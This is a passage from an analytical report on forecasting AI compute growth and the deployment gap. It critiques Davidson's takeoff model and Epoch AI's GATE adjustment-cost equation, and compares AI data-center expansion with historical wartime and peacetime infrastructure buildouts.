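Another critic found in the code that raising the threshold for 100% automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while leaving the threshold for 20% unchanged, makes wake-up come about two and a half years earlier. The code spaces all the thresholds in proportion to the gap between these two, so widening it also lowers the thresholds below 20%, and the threshold for 5% falls about 12-fold. Since wake-up triggers the surge in spending, making the hardest tasks harder leads companies to buy chips sooner. Davidson replied that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. The guess is reasonable,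 but the start of the hardware boom shouldn't depend on it.

### Newer inputs

The model's inputs soon became outdated. A later re-run, which started from the AI systems of late 2024, replaced growth in effective training compute of about 2.5-fold a year with Epoch AI's estimate of about 12-fold. That change alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The re-run also lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on its author's estimate that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the two changes together moved the forecast to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and for uncertainty, the author's average was about 2030, the same year that Crox got by updating the growth rates. About half of the shift from 2040 to late 2028 comes from a judgment about how much research AI could already do, which is much harder to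 check than the growth of compute.

The table compares Davidson's inputs with the more recent measurements described earlier.

| Input | Davidson's model | Recent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency in training | 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year |
| Effective compute of the largest training run | 2.5-fold a year, rising to about 5-fold at wake-up | 10.7-fold a year |
| World compute | About 1.6-fold a year after wake-up | 2.6-fold a year, AI chips only |
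| Runtime need of an AI worker | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ effective FLOP per second | 3 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴ physical, for GPT-5 on software tasks |

The comparison for world compute is loose, because Davidson counted all chips, and AI chips can grow faster by taking fab capacity from other products. The re-run therefore left the growth rate of the world's total chip spending unchanged. It also found that raising this rate after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year brought takeoff forward by only about four months.

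The runtime figures are closer than they seem. If software has cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of three every year since 2020, the default of 1.7 × 10¹⁶ was equivalent to about 7 × 10¹³ physical FLOP per second by 2025, which is within the range for GPT-5. The agreement may be partly luck, since GPT-5's range covers only tasks it can already do, while the default covers every cognitive task.

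More recent forecasts, such as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also put automation of research in the early 2030s. But research employs a small share of workers, so it could be automated long before there are enough chips to automate everything else. *GATE* makes rapid additions to the compute stock more expensive, which is meant to capture some of that delay.

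The lower threshold in the re-run also weakens Davidson's finding that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck. The cluster for a 10⁷-second training run of 2 × 10³² FLOP could run 1.2 billion AI workers, a third of the human workforce, at the default runtime need, compared with six trillion in the original. The rest of the world's compute could make up the difference if its owners switched it to running AI workers, but only narrowly, and not if software has greatly reduced the compute needed for training without reducing the compute needed to run models.

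## Spending-growth ceilings and adjustment costs as stand-ins for building limits

Davidson's one-year delay applies only to better chips. His model limits the number of chips with a growth ceiling, an upper limit on how fast spending on compute can rise. That one number stands in for all the construction an expansion would need. To model the construction directly, he would have had to track how close fabs, packaging plants, data centers and power plants were to completion, with a cost and a lead time for every stage. There is little public evidence on those stages, while large technology companies publish their spending every quarter.

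A ceiling on spending growth can also cover limits other than construction, such as investors' doubts. But because it combines them all, a forecaster could not work out from the model how far to raise the ceiling if power plants took two years less to build.

A ceiling on spending mostly represents the time suppliers need to expand and their caution in doing so, because lack of money is probably not the main limit. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending out of its 2025 earnings alone.

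### Ceilings in takeoff models

Cotra's forecast limits the level of spending. Once the largest training run costs 1% of American GDP, spending on it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full report, calculates that effective training compute grows about 2.3-fold a year before the limit and 1.8-fold after it. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap between a weaker AI and one that can do every cognitive task takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. A ceiling can therefore delay the arrival date as well as the substitution date.

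Davidson limits the growth of spending instead. Investment rises fairly slowly until wake-up, then doubles every three years, which amounts to a ceiling of 26% a year. This ceiling allows for the time fabs take to build, but he didn't derive it from a model of chip production. In a footnote to *Takeoff speeds report*, he says that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, depending on how fast production can grow, and that he hadn't analyzed the size of the effect.

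The ceiling has little influence on his results. The model usually has enough compute for 10 billion AI workers less than two years after it trains the first AI that can do every cognitive task. By then AI is improving chips and software very quickly, and the high training threshold means the starting workforce is already large. A higher ceiling also made little difference in the later re-run.

Davidson's model assumes that companies invest faster after wake-up, instead of having them compare costs and profits to decide how much to invest. He has called this a significant weakness of the report. For example, he said AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they can't raise much more than $5 billion for a training run, even after wake-up. In that case, growth of 26% a year could be too high, however fast suppliers could build.

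The AI Futures Project's model also uses assumptions about how companies divide compute between experiments, training and running AI. One of its developers explained that the best division is hard even to define. A company that wants the strongest possible model at the end of the year should put all its compute into experiments and then switch everything to training on one particular day, which no real company would do. Calculating the best plan under simplified constraints often gives extreme answers, and *GATE* has the same problem with investment.

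### The adjustment cost in GATE

In *GATE*, a "social planner" chooses how much to invest. This is an imaginary decision-maker who wants to maximize the value of everyone's consumption over time. The planner faces no growth ceiling but pays more per chip to expand faster. With some of the symbols renamed, the equation is

cost of new hardware = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

*GATE* measures the compute stock, Q, in FLOP per year. H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware buys at ordinary prices, which Epoch AI sets at 10¹⁸ based on an H100 price of about $40,000. Q/H is therefore the cost of buying the whole stock again. The expansion rate, x, is the hardware added per year as a share of the stock.

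The other two symbols set the penalty for speed. The exponent χ (chi) determines how steeply the cost rises, and a is a timescale in years. The penalty becomes serious at a growth rate of roughly 1/a. Subtracting 1 makes the cost zero when the planner adds nothing, and dividing by χ × a makes very small additions cost the ordinary price.

The default for a is two years, based on a study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The default for χ is 4, which is a judgment. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that chip supply is much harder to expand. The table shows the average price the planner pays, as a multiple of the ordinary price, for the default values and for both ends of the ranges Epoch AI allows.

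| Hardware added per year, as a share of the stock | χ = 3, a = 1 | Default: χ = 4, a = 2 | χ = 5, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 300% | 7 | 100 | 6,200 |

These figures are averages, and the last chip costs more than the average. At the default values, a planner who adds 100% a year pays 27 times the ordinary price for that last chip.

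The paper's example of the penalty appears to be wrong. Epoch AI writes that with χ = 2 and a = 1, investing an amount equal to the value of the current stock each year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of about 27%, with the other 73% turning into hardware, so Epoch AI may have swapped the two shares.

### How a cap, a lag and an adjustment cost differ

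*GATE* represents a fab's two-year construction time as a higher price for hardware, but the hardware still joins the stock as soon as the planner pays for it. A growth ceiling or a response lag would represent this delay differently.

Suppose the compute stock is 1 unit on the arrival date, companies are adding 1 unit a year, and investors suddenly want to add 10 a year. The table shows the stock at the end of each year under three rules, assuming no hardware wears out. With a cap, annual additions can at most double each year. With a lag, the extra orders take three years to start arriving. With an adjustment cost set to *GATE*'s default values, investors immediately raise their spending tenfold and keep it there.

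| Years after arrival | Cap | Lag | Adjustment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 35 | 24 | 50 |

After three years the cap has produced almost five times as much new hardware as the lag. Some of that hardware couldn't exist if it had to come from fabs that investors ordered on the arrival date. A forecaster who uses a cap instead of a lag will therefore tend to overestimate the number of AI workers in the first few years, which matter most for the deployment gap. The error reverses for very large expansions. If investors wanted a hundredfold increase in additions, a cap of one doubling a year would take almost seven years to allow it, while the lag would still be three years.

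Under the adjustment cost, ten times the money buys only 2.2 times as much hardware in the first year. In the fourth year it buys 14 times as much, because the stock has grown and each addition is a smaller share of it. Tying the cost to the stock is a weakness of the equation, because suppliers' ability to produce chips depends on how many they have been making recently, and the number already installed in data centers is only a rough guide to that.

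Each rule fits a different part of the buildout. A lag fits new fabs, because a fab can't make chips without a clean room, however much is spent. Adjustment costs fit steps that money can speed up, such as buying another customer's place in a queue or upgrading an existing fab. A ceiling fits investors who want to see returns before they commit more. The response-lag formula combines a lag with a ceiling, since its later growth rate, h₂, is a ceiling that applies once the lag ends.

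### Wear and heat

*GATE* also assumes that 30% of the compute stock wears out each year. The figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years, so 30% may be too high. Epoch AI also justifies the rate by obsolescence, but an obsolete chip can run as many AI workers as when it was new. Obsolescence reduces the AI workforce only if the owner switches the chip off, for example to free electricity for a better one.

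Wear matters less when the stock is growing fast. If companies add twice the existing stock in a year, with a 30% wear rate the stock grows about 2.7-fold instead of threefold. If they add half the existing stock, the stock grows by about 24% instead of 50%. The planner also pays the adjustment cost on replacements, so keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the ordinary price.

The last physical limit in *GATE* is heat. Computers turn electricity into heat, and the paper caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. This is what chips at the limit of their possible efficiency could do with 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off each year. The formula is

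usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / limit)

so only half of a stock as large as the limit would be usable. The limit is high enough for 200 trillion AI workers on the hardest tasks in the model. Even the lowest value that Epoch AI considers would allow about 86 billion. The heat limit therefore has no practical effect on the substitution date, and shortages of power equipment would matter long before it.

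### Checking the adjustment cost against 2025

*GATE* starts in 2025 with $200 billion a year of spending on compute and 10²⁸ FLOP a year of compute for running AI. If the starting hardware stock is also 10²⁸ FLOP a year, then under the equation $200 billion adds hardware at a rate of about 128% a year, at nearly 16 times the ordinary price. After accounting for wear, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in a year, close to the rough tripling that Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

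The match depends on a starting stock that is much too small. Epoch AI took published estimates of around 10²⁹ FLOP a year and cut them tenfold because AI couldn't use all of that capacity. Its later chip counts imply that manufacturers had sold nearly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, enough for about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. With that stock, $200 billion would offset wear and add only about 6%. Tripling the stock, as happened in 2025, would require more than $5 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs's baseline, derived from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's revenue, puts all AI capital spending in 2026 at $765 billion.

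The low end of Epoch AI's ranges gives a much more realistic figure. With χ = 3 and a = 1, tripling the stock requires about $0.9 trillion a year. At the high end it requires about $130 trillion, more than the world's annual output. The estimates are probably too high partly because the equation counts scarcity twice. The $40,000 price of an H100 already included Nvidia's high margins from the chip shortage, and *GATE* then multiplies that price again for fast growth. A modeler who keeps the equation should use values near the low end, or start from what chips cost to make.

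These low values make speed cheaper, so they can't explain why companies don't expand much faster than they do.

### The $25 trillion result

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best plan in *GATE* is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* gave a similar figure, nearly $20 trillion a year, as an example of an unrealistic prediction. Real commitments were far smaller, and the most famous, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion.

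The planner invests so much because full automation is so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that can do every task would take over much of that work. Reaching full automation six months sooner could therefore be worth about $25 trillion, enough to justify an enormous adjustment cost. If the planner spent all $25 trillion on hardware at the model's starting values, it would pay about 460 times the ordinary price. That sum is 125 times the real spending in the model's starting year, but it would add hardware only about four times as fast.

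Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the figure down. They first added an "R&D wedge" to account for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research, but initial investment barely changed. They then added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and investment fell to around 15% of world output, which is still roughly $16 trillion. They were not entirely sure why the gap between the model's figure and actual investment was so large. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes, or might know something about the economy that the model gets wrong. They also took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they noted that AI's harms to others count against this conclusion.

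Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the same prediction dubious, and a footnote notes that models like *GATE* "do not very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks", meaning steps that have to happen one after another. It also says that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

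Potlogea and Ho defend leaving such bottlenecks out. They argue that no single model can include them all, and that the more bottlenecks modelers add to make the results less extreme, the more they may be forcing the answer they want. They also point out that some critics say *GATE* ignores slow adoption and the need for robots, while others say it is too conservative because it leaves out general technological progress and doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without a huge expansion of the economy.

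Worry about forcing the answer is a weak reason to leave out lead times, though it is reasonable for uncertain quantities. TSMC has said how long its fabs take to build and ramp up, and a modeler can use those figures without looking at how they affect the forecast. *GATE* already includes an adjustment cost whose exponent is a guess, so the model relies on judgment even without lead times.

Adding a lag wouldn't necessarily shrink the $25 trillion, since slow construction is also a reason to start early, but it would change when growth occurs. With its default values, *GATE* projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If hardware took three years to arrive, chips ordered in 2025 couldn't contribute to growth until 2028.

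### Choosing a ceiling from recent spending

Recent data support a wide range of values for a growth ceiling. The Goldman Sachs baseline grows 16% a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Davidson's ceiling after wake-up is 26%. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44% in 2026. The five largest cloud companies' plans for 2026 amount to a 190% increase over two years, or about 70% a year.

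These figures measure different things. The cloud companies' budgets include buildings and power, and some of the added spending goes to higher prices when chips are scarce, so their growth can overstate hardware growth. Davidson's 26% covers all the world's chips. AI chips have grown faster by taking fab capacity from other products, which can't continue for long at TSMC. As a single ceiling for the next several years, TSMC's 44% looks like the best of these because its fabs make most advanced AI chips. It is still rough, since part of that growth comes from higher prices.

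The table shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that AI able to do most jobs arrives now, that the compute stock triples in the first year, as in 2025, and that the ceiling limits spending growth after that. FLOP per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, the starting rate in *GATE*, and no chips retire. The last two columns show how long the AI workforce takes to grow a hundredfold.

| Ceiling on spending growth | Growth in annual chip output, in FLOP per second | No software gains | Threefold software gains a year |
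|---|---|---|---|
| 16% a year | 1.5-fold | 7.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 26% | 1.7-fold | 7.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 44% | 1.9-fold | 6.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 70% | 2.2-fold | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

Without software gains, raising the spending-growth ceiling from 16% to 70% brings the substitution date forward by 2.7 years. With threefold software gains, the date moves forward by only about two months, because the workforce reaches its target before the ceiling has had much time to limit spending growth.

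The ceiling matters more if it has been in force for years before arrival, because the stock is by then growing at the capped rate and there is no tripling in the first year. A hundredfold increase then takes 5.7 to 10.9 years without software gains and 2.4 to 3.0 years with them. The ceiling would also have delayed arrival by slowing the growth of training runs.

The choice of ceiling also matters more when the target is larger. If arrival comes now and the workforce has to grow from a million AI workers to a billion, then without software improvements it takes 13 years under the 16% ceiling and 8 years under the 70% ceiling. With threefold software gains, it takes 3.8 and 3.4 years, respectively.

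## How fast earlier infrastructure was built

The ceilings on spending growth compared above range from 16% to 70% a year. As an independent check, we can look at the several times governments and companies have expanded a physical industry as fast as they could. Their growth rates give a rough idea of how fast companies might expand if AI that can do most jobs suddenly made chips far more valuable.

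### Choosing what to measure

Earlier buildouts can supply two inputs to the response-lag formula. The time from first order to volume production corresponds to L, the delay before extra hardware arrives. The yearly growth factor after that corresponds to h₂, the faster growth rate.

Physical capacity, such as gigawatts of power plants or miles of track, shows how large an industry was when it grew at a given rate. Investment as a share of GDP shows how much of the economy a buildout used, which helps judge how long fast growth can last. Neither measure goes directly into the formula.

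A growth factor can describe either yearly output or the total stock, and the two can grow at very different rates. An industry with 100 machines installed that makes 10 a year can double its output and still enlarge the stock by only 20%. The difference is smaller for AI chips. The compute stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year.

### Wartime production

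The fastest cases come from wars. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares yearly output growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. The factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47 for American tanks and from 1.32 to 1.91 for Soviet tanks. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases the rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

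Annual growth in American synthetic rubber rose from almost nothing to 4.65-fold, but the industry still took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Rubber is a better comparison for new chip fabs than fighter planes are, because the United States had very little rubber capacity to convert.

American yards delivered about 1.1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1941 and about 19 million in 1943. Part of the increase came from new yards, which built many of the standard Liberty ships. But the builders had chosen a simple, old-fashioned design that unskilled workers could weld together from prefabricated sections, whereas AI companies want the newest chips, which are the hardest to make.

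### Peacetime buildouts

The table compares the wartime cases with seven others. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The growth factors for railways, ships, reactors, gas plants, high-speed rail and solar come from dividing round, widely cited totals, so they are precise enough to distinguish 1.15 from 1.5 but not from 1.2.

| Buildout | What grew | Growth per year | Decision to volume | Share of GDP |
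|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railways, 1870–1890 | Track, 53,000 to 165,000 miles | 1.06-fold | – | 2.2% on average |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | Yearly output | 2.8-fold | – | 38% in 1944, all war spending |
| American merchant ships, 1941–43 | Yearly output, 1.1 to 19 million tons | 4.2-fold | About 2 years | Included above |
| French nuclear power, 1980–90 | Capacity, 14 to 56 GW | 1.15-fold | 6 years | – |
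| American telecom and fiber, 1995–2000 | Yearly investment, $47 to $121 billion | 1.21-fold | – | 1.2% at the peak |
| American gas-fired power, 2000–03 | Capacity, 220 to 355 GW | 1.17-fold | 2–3 years | – |
| Chinese high-speed rail, 2013–24 | Track, 11,000 to 48,000 km | 1.14-fold | About 3 years for the Beijing–Shanghai line | – |
| Solar power worldwide, 2010–24 | Capacity, 40 to 1,860 GW | 1.3-fold | About 1 year for a Chinese factory | – |
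| Leading-edge fabs, 2019–26 | EUV machines sold, 26 a year to 17 a quarter | 1.15-fold | 3–5 years | – |

French reactors, American gas plants, Chinese high-speed rail and EUV machines all grew by 14% to 17% a year. These rates are similar partly by chance, since other start and end years would give different figures. The EUV row also doesn't account for newer machines being faster, so wafer capacity grew by more than 15% a year. Still, ASML plans to expand EUV output by nearly a third a year, about twice the rate it has managed since 2019.

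The French government decided on a large reactor program in 1974, but the program added almost no capacity until its first reactors reached the grid in 1980. It then added about 4 GW a year for a decade. A lag fits this pattern much better than a growth ceiling does.

### How fast AI hardware has grown

Epoch AI compared the growth of AI training compute with some of the fastest expansions in recent history, in a study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. Training compute was growing about 4-fold a year. At their peaks, mobile phone adoption grew 2-fold a year (1980–87), solar installation 1.5-fold (2001–10) and human genome sequencing 3.3-fold (2008–15).

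AI looks unprecedented in that comparison partly because the figures count different things. The number of mobile phones grows only when people get more phones, while training compute grows when developers buy more chips, use faster chips, train for longer or put more of their hardware into one run.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, separated some of these causes. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, about half from more chips (1.6-fold a year) and half from faster ones (also 1.6-fold). Power use grew 2.0-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the trend in the largest machines may not match the trend in the total stock.

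More recent measurements show growth at least as fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the same rate for the total capacity of the world's AI chips since 2022. That period includes the rush of 2023, and measured growth has since been slower, at about 2.5-fold a year for chip sales.

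Railway track and gas plants don't become 1.6 times as productive each year, as AI chips do, so most of the table is best compared with growth in the number of chips or in power. On those measures, the leading AI supercomputers grew between 1.6-fold and 2.0-fold a year, about as fast as mobile phones at their peak and much faster than every peacetime case in the table. Growth in FLOP is better compared with genome sequencing, because sequencing machines were also improving quickly.

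A calculation based on the total stock of AI compute gives a similar result. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, so if the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, its power use grows about 1.9-fold a year.

### Small industries and large ones

Most fast growth rates come from industries that were tiny at the time. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, doubles only every eight years. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid trend anomalous, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

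The same slowdown appears within single industries. China's high-speed rail network grew about 1.75-fold a year from 2008 to 2013, from 700 to 11,000 km, and 1.14-fold a year after that, even though it added more track each year in the second period. Growth in solar capacity slowed from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, though sustaining 1.3-fold growth for 14 years from a base of 40 GW is the most impressive record in the table. Solar panels are small, identical and easy to make in many places at once, which is less true of advanced chips.

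Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that at this scale, building compute any faster would take dramatic economic changes. The 2.0-fold growth in power that Pilz and colleagues measured began in 2019, when the leading machine had fewer than 28,000 chips, so it describes the industry's past growth better than its future growth.

### Converted factories and forgotten failures

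Wartime governments could order car companies to build tanks instead of cars. AI companies can't do that, but they can outbid other buyers, and they already have. Henderson's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* reports that the value of new American data-center construction rose by $48 billion in two years to $85 billion a year, while all other construction fell 8%. New housing alone fell by $29 billion. Data-center construction therefore grew about 1.5-fold a year, partly by displacing new housing.

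Apartment builders can switch to data centers within months. Chipmaking has much less capacity left to convert, because high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already dominates TSMC's sales.

The list of cases is also biased toward success. People remember the French reactor program because it worked. American utilities ordered large numbers of reactors in the same period and then canceled more than 100 of them. A random sample of all the large expansions that governments and companies have announced would show slower growth and more abandoned plans. Epoch AI's comparison uses peak years for each technology, which biases the figures further upward. However, AI has already grown fast for several years, so the worst failures are a poor guide to it as well.

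Denain and Rivière applied the historical acceleration to robots and estimated that production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, assuming that demand surges at the end of 2027. They also made an estimate from factory building times and the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, and found 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The historical estimate was two to three times as high as the plausible range because companies would spend much of the first year building factories and would then be limited by the supply of reducers.

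Applying their method to AI chips would overestimate growth for another reason. Multiplying the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, but the current rate already reflects the demand shock of 2023. The arrival of AI that can do most jobs would be a second shock to an industry whose suppliers are already running at full capacity.

### Investment as a share of the economy

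Van Nieuwerburgh (*Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026) estimates that the United States will complete 183 GW of new data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Including money spent on projects that finish later, the investment would average 3.63% of American GDP from 2025 to 2032. According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, he puts investment in the railroads of the late 1800s at 2.2% of GDP a year, and in the interstate highways and the 1990s telecom expansion at just over 1% each.

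These shares are rough estimates. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put them at 2.4% for railroads, 1.6% for highways, 0.8% for telecom and 2.8% for AI. The AI figure rose partly because the later draft adds spending on projects that will still be unfinished in 2032.

The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts peak railroad spending at 6% of GDP and American spending on the Second World War at 37.8% in 1944. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the telecom and fiber peak at 1.2% in 2000 and the housing peak at 6.6% in 2005. The housing figure is probably the best modern evidence of how much the American economy can put into one kind of construction without a war.

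Estimates of AI's current share of US GDP run from under 1% to about 2%, depending on what they count. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. That figure counts only investment made in the United States, and only computer purchases above the pre-boom trend. Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides the $670 billion that the largest US technology companies will spend this year by GDP and gets about 2%. Some of that money goes abroad or to ordinary cloud computing. The 2% figure is more relevant to a forecast of the world's compute stock, since chips in foreign data centers can run AI workers too.

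Spending can grow faster than the amount of hardware it buys. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 71% more on data centers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that computer prices, after falling for decades, rose at a yearly rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If the companies had paid 13.1% more for everything, the 71% increase would have bought only about 51% more.

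### A range for AI capacity

Power is the most convenient unit for a range of physical growth rates because it excludes chip improvements. AI 2027's forecast implies about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 drew 10 to 13 GW. The same forecast has AI power rising from 5 to 62 GW in four years, or 1.9-fold a year.

The share of GDP then limits how long such growth can continue. Suppose AI power capacity doubled over the past year, the additions cost 2% of American GDP, the price per gigawatt stays the same, and nominal GDP grows 5% a year. The table shows the share of GDP each growth rate would require if companies sustained it for five years.

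| Average growth in AI power capacity | Capacity after five years | Growth in yearly spending | Spending in year five, share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 3.7 times today's | 3% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 times | 34% | 7% |
| 1.7-fold | 14 times | 62% | 17% |
| 2.0-fold | 32 times | 100% | 50% |

If spending on the hardware buildout kept doubling every year for five years, it would take a larger share of the economy than the Second World War did. Companies could keep doubling it for a year or two, since one more doubling would bring it to only about 4% of GDP. Over five years, growth of 1.7-fold a year would take spending far above any peacetime buildout, and growth of 1.5-fold a year would take it to about the level of the housing boom.

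The United States doesn't have to pay for the whole buildout. Worldwide spending on data centers is almost $1 trillion, a little under 1% of world output, and in the 1.7-fold row it would reach about 8% by the fifth year. That is extreme but possible if AI is earning a great deal by then. Without such earnings, the money would run out earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that even for his smaller buildout, investors need the AI industry to earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, which would mean revenue growth of roughly 80% a year.

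At the low end, if companies repeated this year's additions every year, capacity would reach 3.5 times today's level, growing about 1.3-fold a year. For AI capacity to grow only 1.15-fold a year, as French reactors or Chinese railways did, construction would have to shrink by about 30% every year. That could happen in a bust, as it did with American gas plants after 2003, but it would have little to do with how fast anyone can build.

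A defensible range for growth in AI power capacity over the next five years is therefore 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, with 1.5-fold as the middle. Other evidence supports that middle figure. American data-center construction has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and so have the four cloud companies' purchases after the rough adjustment for prices. Using utilities' plans in 2024, Epoch AI judged that total data-center capacity could grow by 10–30% a year and the part used for AI by 47%, since AI would take most of the new capacity. Adding Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW to the roughly 57 GW that the United States has now gives growth of about 23% a year for data centers of all kinds.

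The compute stock grows faster because chips keep getting more efficient. If performance per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, the range for the stock's annual growth becomes 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold, with a middle of about 1.95-fold. At the middle rate, the stock grows 28-fold in five years. This is close to the roughly 30-fold growth in the earlier calculation, where the stock triples over the next year and chip output then grows by 55% a year.

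| Growth in AI power capacity | Growth in compute stock | Compute stock after five years | Gap for 100 times the workers, no software gains | Gap with threefold software gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 14 times today's | 8.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.95-fold | 28 times | 6.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 53 times | 5.8 years | 2.4 years |

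After five years, the top of the range gives nearly four times as much hardware as the bottom, a wide spread given how much data there is. This spread changes the deployment gap by three years if software doesn't improve and by about five months if software improves threefold a year.

Growth might exceed 1.7-fold if AI that can do most jobs arrives during these five years, since its owners could pay much more for hardware and governments might intervene as they did in wartime. The wartime cases suggest that output could then grow 2-fold or more a year. But new fabs would take years to contribute, so for at least the first three years after such AI arrives, forecasts should use the growth that existing orders allow.

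## Building inference capacity before human-level AI arrives

The response-lag formula assumes that companies order extra hardware only once AI that can do most jobs exists. They could also order it earlier, because they expect such AI. If they raise their orders A years before the arrival date, only L − A years of the lag are left at arrival, and the formula becomes

deployment gap = [ln(target / starting workforce) + (h₂ − h₁) × (L − A)] / (h₂ + s)

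In the earlier example with a three-year lag and no software gains, the gap for a hundredfold increase in workers was 4.6 years. It falls to 3.3 years if companies order extra chips three years before human-level AI arrives, and to 2.5 years if they order five years before, because the chips then start arriving two years before the AI does. The increase is measured from the workforce companies would have had without the extra orders.

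Companies can shorten the gap this way even if they don't believe in human-level AI, because the chips they buy to run today's chatbots and coding agents can run AI workers later.

### Spending, contracts and plans

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. The planned total was $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion in October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027. A Bank of America estimate for the largest cloud companies, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), goes up to $1.163 trillion.

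Microsoft's plan fell by $5 billion in October because companies that rent computing capacity to it were delivering late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Deloitte (2026) estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion. At that price, $730 billion would pay for about 19 GW, more than the 10 to 13 GW that all the world's AI chips drew at the end of 2025. The actual increase will be smaller, since some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites that open later.

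The gap between running and announced capacity is easiest to see site by site. The figures in the first three rows come from Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, who cites company filings and Epoch AI's database. The rest come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

| Site | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Memphis | 1.4 GW | Chips installed by the end of June |
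| Amazon's Project Rainier, Indiana | 0.9 GW | Running |
| Microsoft's Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2.3 GW | Planned for May 2028 |
| OpenAI's Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Electricity contract, delivery in phases from 2028 to 2032 |
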